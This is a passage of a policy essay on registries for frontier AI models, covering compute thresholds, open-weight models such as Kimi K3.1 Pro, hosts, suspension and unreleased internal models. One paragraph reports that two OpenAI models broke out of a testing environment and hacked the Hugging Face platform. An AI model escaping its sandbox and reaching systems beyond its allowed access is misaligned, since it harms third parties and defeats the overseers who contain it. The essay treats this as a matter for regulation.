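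In December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that goes further in this direction. It targets the five AI developers that are advancing fastest, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). That rule is simple to apply to famous companies, but somebody has to decide which developer ranks fifth and is covered, and which ranks sixth and is not.

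Company thresholds miss newcomers, including a careless domestic firm that spends too little to meet them. They are also hard to apply to a foreign developer whose accounts officials can't inspect. They determine only which companies must register, so a law would still need to specify which of a company's dozens of models, many of them small experiments, belong in the registry.

The best replacement is probably a mixture of methods. A company above the spending line would register every general-purpose model above a low compute floor, and any other developer would register a model that scores near the frontier. Compute would still trigger notices from cloud customers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly recommended using compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and updating the compute threshold and adding other measures over time.

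California can't quickly change which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general do so by regulation. Lawmakers removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly committee's analysis. The Department of Technology can now only send the legislature recommended changes each year.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the open-weight gap

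In her February 2026 paper, Hadfield set open-weight models aside because of their size, but that reason was out of date within months. She acknowledged that smaller models might come to need regulation, and she cited DeepSeek as a sign that powerful models might become open. By December, the best open-weight models were at or very near the frontier.

Raschka measured the gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the true frontier could be larger. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging models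 from different years by one set of benchmarks, but that matters less for models released a few months apart.

Moonshot is the obvious party to register Kimi, the strongest open-weight model in the world, but it might not have to if the threshold is 10^26 training operations. The model has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), but models of this kind normally use only a fraction of them at a time. If the fraction were 100 billion and the training data 50 trillion tokens (both invented figures), the usual rule of thumb would give 3 × 10^25 operations before post-training, which is below the threshold.

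Under a lower threshold or one based on capability, Moonshot would have to register, and it would have a commercial reason to do so. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot sold API access from 23 October, twelve days before it planned to release the weights, at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Output cost $10 per million tokens, so a bank buying 10 billion output tokens a year would save about $100,000 by choosing Kimi. A moderate fine on the bank for using an unregistered model would cancel that saving, and Moonshot would lose the customer unless it registered.

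If Moonshot still refused to register Kimi, no one else would have to under definitions like California's. That definition of a "frontier developer" covers only companies that have themselves used enough computing to meet the threshold, so it excludes a company that only hosts or fine-tunes Kimi. A registration law could copy EU chemicals law, under which an importer registers a substance made abroad. The first American host to sell access to Kimi would file what it knows, such as the model's origin, its parameter count and the results of the host's own tests. The host couldn't supply the training compute, but the entry would still name a responsible company, which is much better than having no entry.

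Hosts are also the best candidates to refuse an unregistered model. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs other developers' models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Officials could extend this refusal to marketplaces and download sites, and to businesses that run the model themselves if the law covers use.

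Running Kimi in-house takes at least 19 H100 chips just to hold its weights, which fill 1.5 terabytes at half a byte per parameter. Large banks can afford that, but most smaller businesses will rent access from a host, where a registry check is possible.

### Suspending a model after copies exist

How much suspension could achieve depends on why officials want it. If they found that Kimi leaked customers' data or wrote insecure code, the people at risk would mostly be lawful businesses and their clients. Hosts would switch the model off and most companies would stop using their own copies, so suspension would achieve nearly all of its purpose.

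If the danger were that criminals used Kimi to attack computer systems, suspension would do very little, because criminals would keep their copies and foreign hosts would go on serving the model. Suspension would have been more effective during the twelve days when Kimi was available only through hosted access, because officials could have cut off domestic customers. They still could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights in China.

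Open-weight models also limit how long suspending a closed model would be effective. By Raschka's measure, several major open-weight releases since 2024 trailed the best closed models by roughly two to six months. So if officials suspended a closed model because of a dangerous capability, an open-weight model of similar general ability might be available within months, though general scores don't track every dangerous skill. A suspension that works for half a year is useful mainly because it gives time to prepare defences.

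Officials couldn't recall Amazon's Ergo either, even though Amazon isn't a foreign developer. Amazon has assets in the United States and sells to the US government, so officials could use almost any method to get Ergo registered.

### Models that stay inside the company

The best models are often unreleased. 机器之心 reports that the charts Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The public knows about these three because Anthropic chose to include them. If developers had to register models only at public deployment, the registry would contain none of them.

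Without a sale, three methods remain. Direct penalties apply if the law requires registration when training or internal use begins. A customer check applies to developers that rent their computing, as Anthropic does from Amazon and Google, but it would miss a model that Google trained entirely on its own machines. A government could also require suppliers, through its contracts, to register their internal models as well as the one on offer. This would work on most leading developers, because they want government customers, though a court might question whether an unreleased model is relevant to the purchase.

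A legislature could get some help from buyers by letting officials suspend the registration of the models a developer sells if it hid an internal model. Customers would then have to stop using the suspended models. That would be a far heavier penalty than New York's $1,000 a day, so it would need a court's approval, and it would still depend on someone finding the hidden model.

Existing disclosure duties cover internal use only partly:

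- The risk summaries that SB 53 requires go to California's Office of Emergency Services, through a confidential channel that the California Legislature provided for. A summary could show officials that an internal model exists, but the duty is to describe risks, not to list models.
- New York's filing duty can apply to a company that never releases its model, but the form names only the company.
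- The EU's notification duty applies to companies that put models on the EU market. The act's preamble generally excludes models used purely for a company's internal processes, if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.
- Biden's 2023 order required reports during training, but it is no longer in force.

The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's first AI safety law, according to the state's government (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The hack began when two OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, and later asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from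 California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

Some companies now voluntarily disclose more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators would be very unlikely to miss a major unregistered model, but a company that wanted to hide one wouldn't invite them.

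Bonta and Becker's bill would make part of this compulsory. It would cap the share of computing that the five companies may devote to AI that improves itself, and require independently verified monthly safety reports. Officials couldn't enforce the cap without knowing what each company trains internally, so the bill would give them much of the information that a registry of internal models would contain.

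### Whether refusing to register is a warning sign

Hadfield and her co-authors also made an argument for registration in 2023 that doesn't depend on catching every developer. They wrote that registration separates scrupulous developers from those less willing to follow even a light rule, who therefore deserve a closer look from law enforcement. They expected most or all of the developers that comply to mean no harm.

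The argument is sound within limits. In the earlier market of 1,000 models, 40 need registration and 36 have it. Suppose four of the 40 come from developers with something to hide, two of those four are registered anyway, and two honest firms each forget to register one. Half of the four missing models are then worth investigating, compared with a tenth of all 40. That improvement would help officials with a small staff.

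But it requires officials to know which four are missing. If they can see only that 964 models have no entry, the absence of an entry is almost worthless as a warning, because only two of those models come from developers with something to hide. Meanwhile, the two bad developers that did register would look respectable just for filling in a short form.

A refusal can also have an innocent explanation. Moonshot might decline to send an American agency details of its training because its own government forbade it, or because it wanted to protect its trade secrets. Officials couldn't conclude from the refusal alone that Moonshot meant harm.

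The argument works best for a prominent model such as Kimi, provided that the registration threshold uses something outsiders can measure. Anyone can test the model and check the registry, so a refusal to register would be public from the first day. The argument works worst for a model that a company keeps to itself, because officials who have never heard of the model can't notice that it is missing from the registry.
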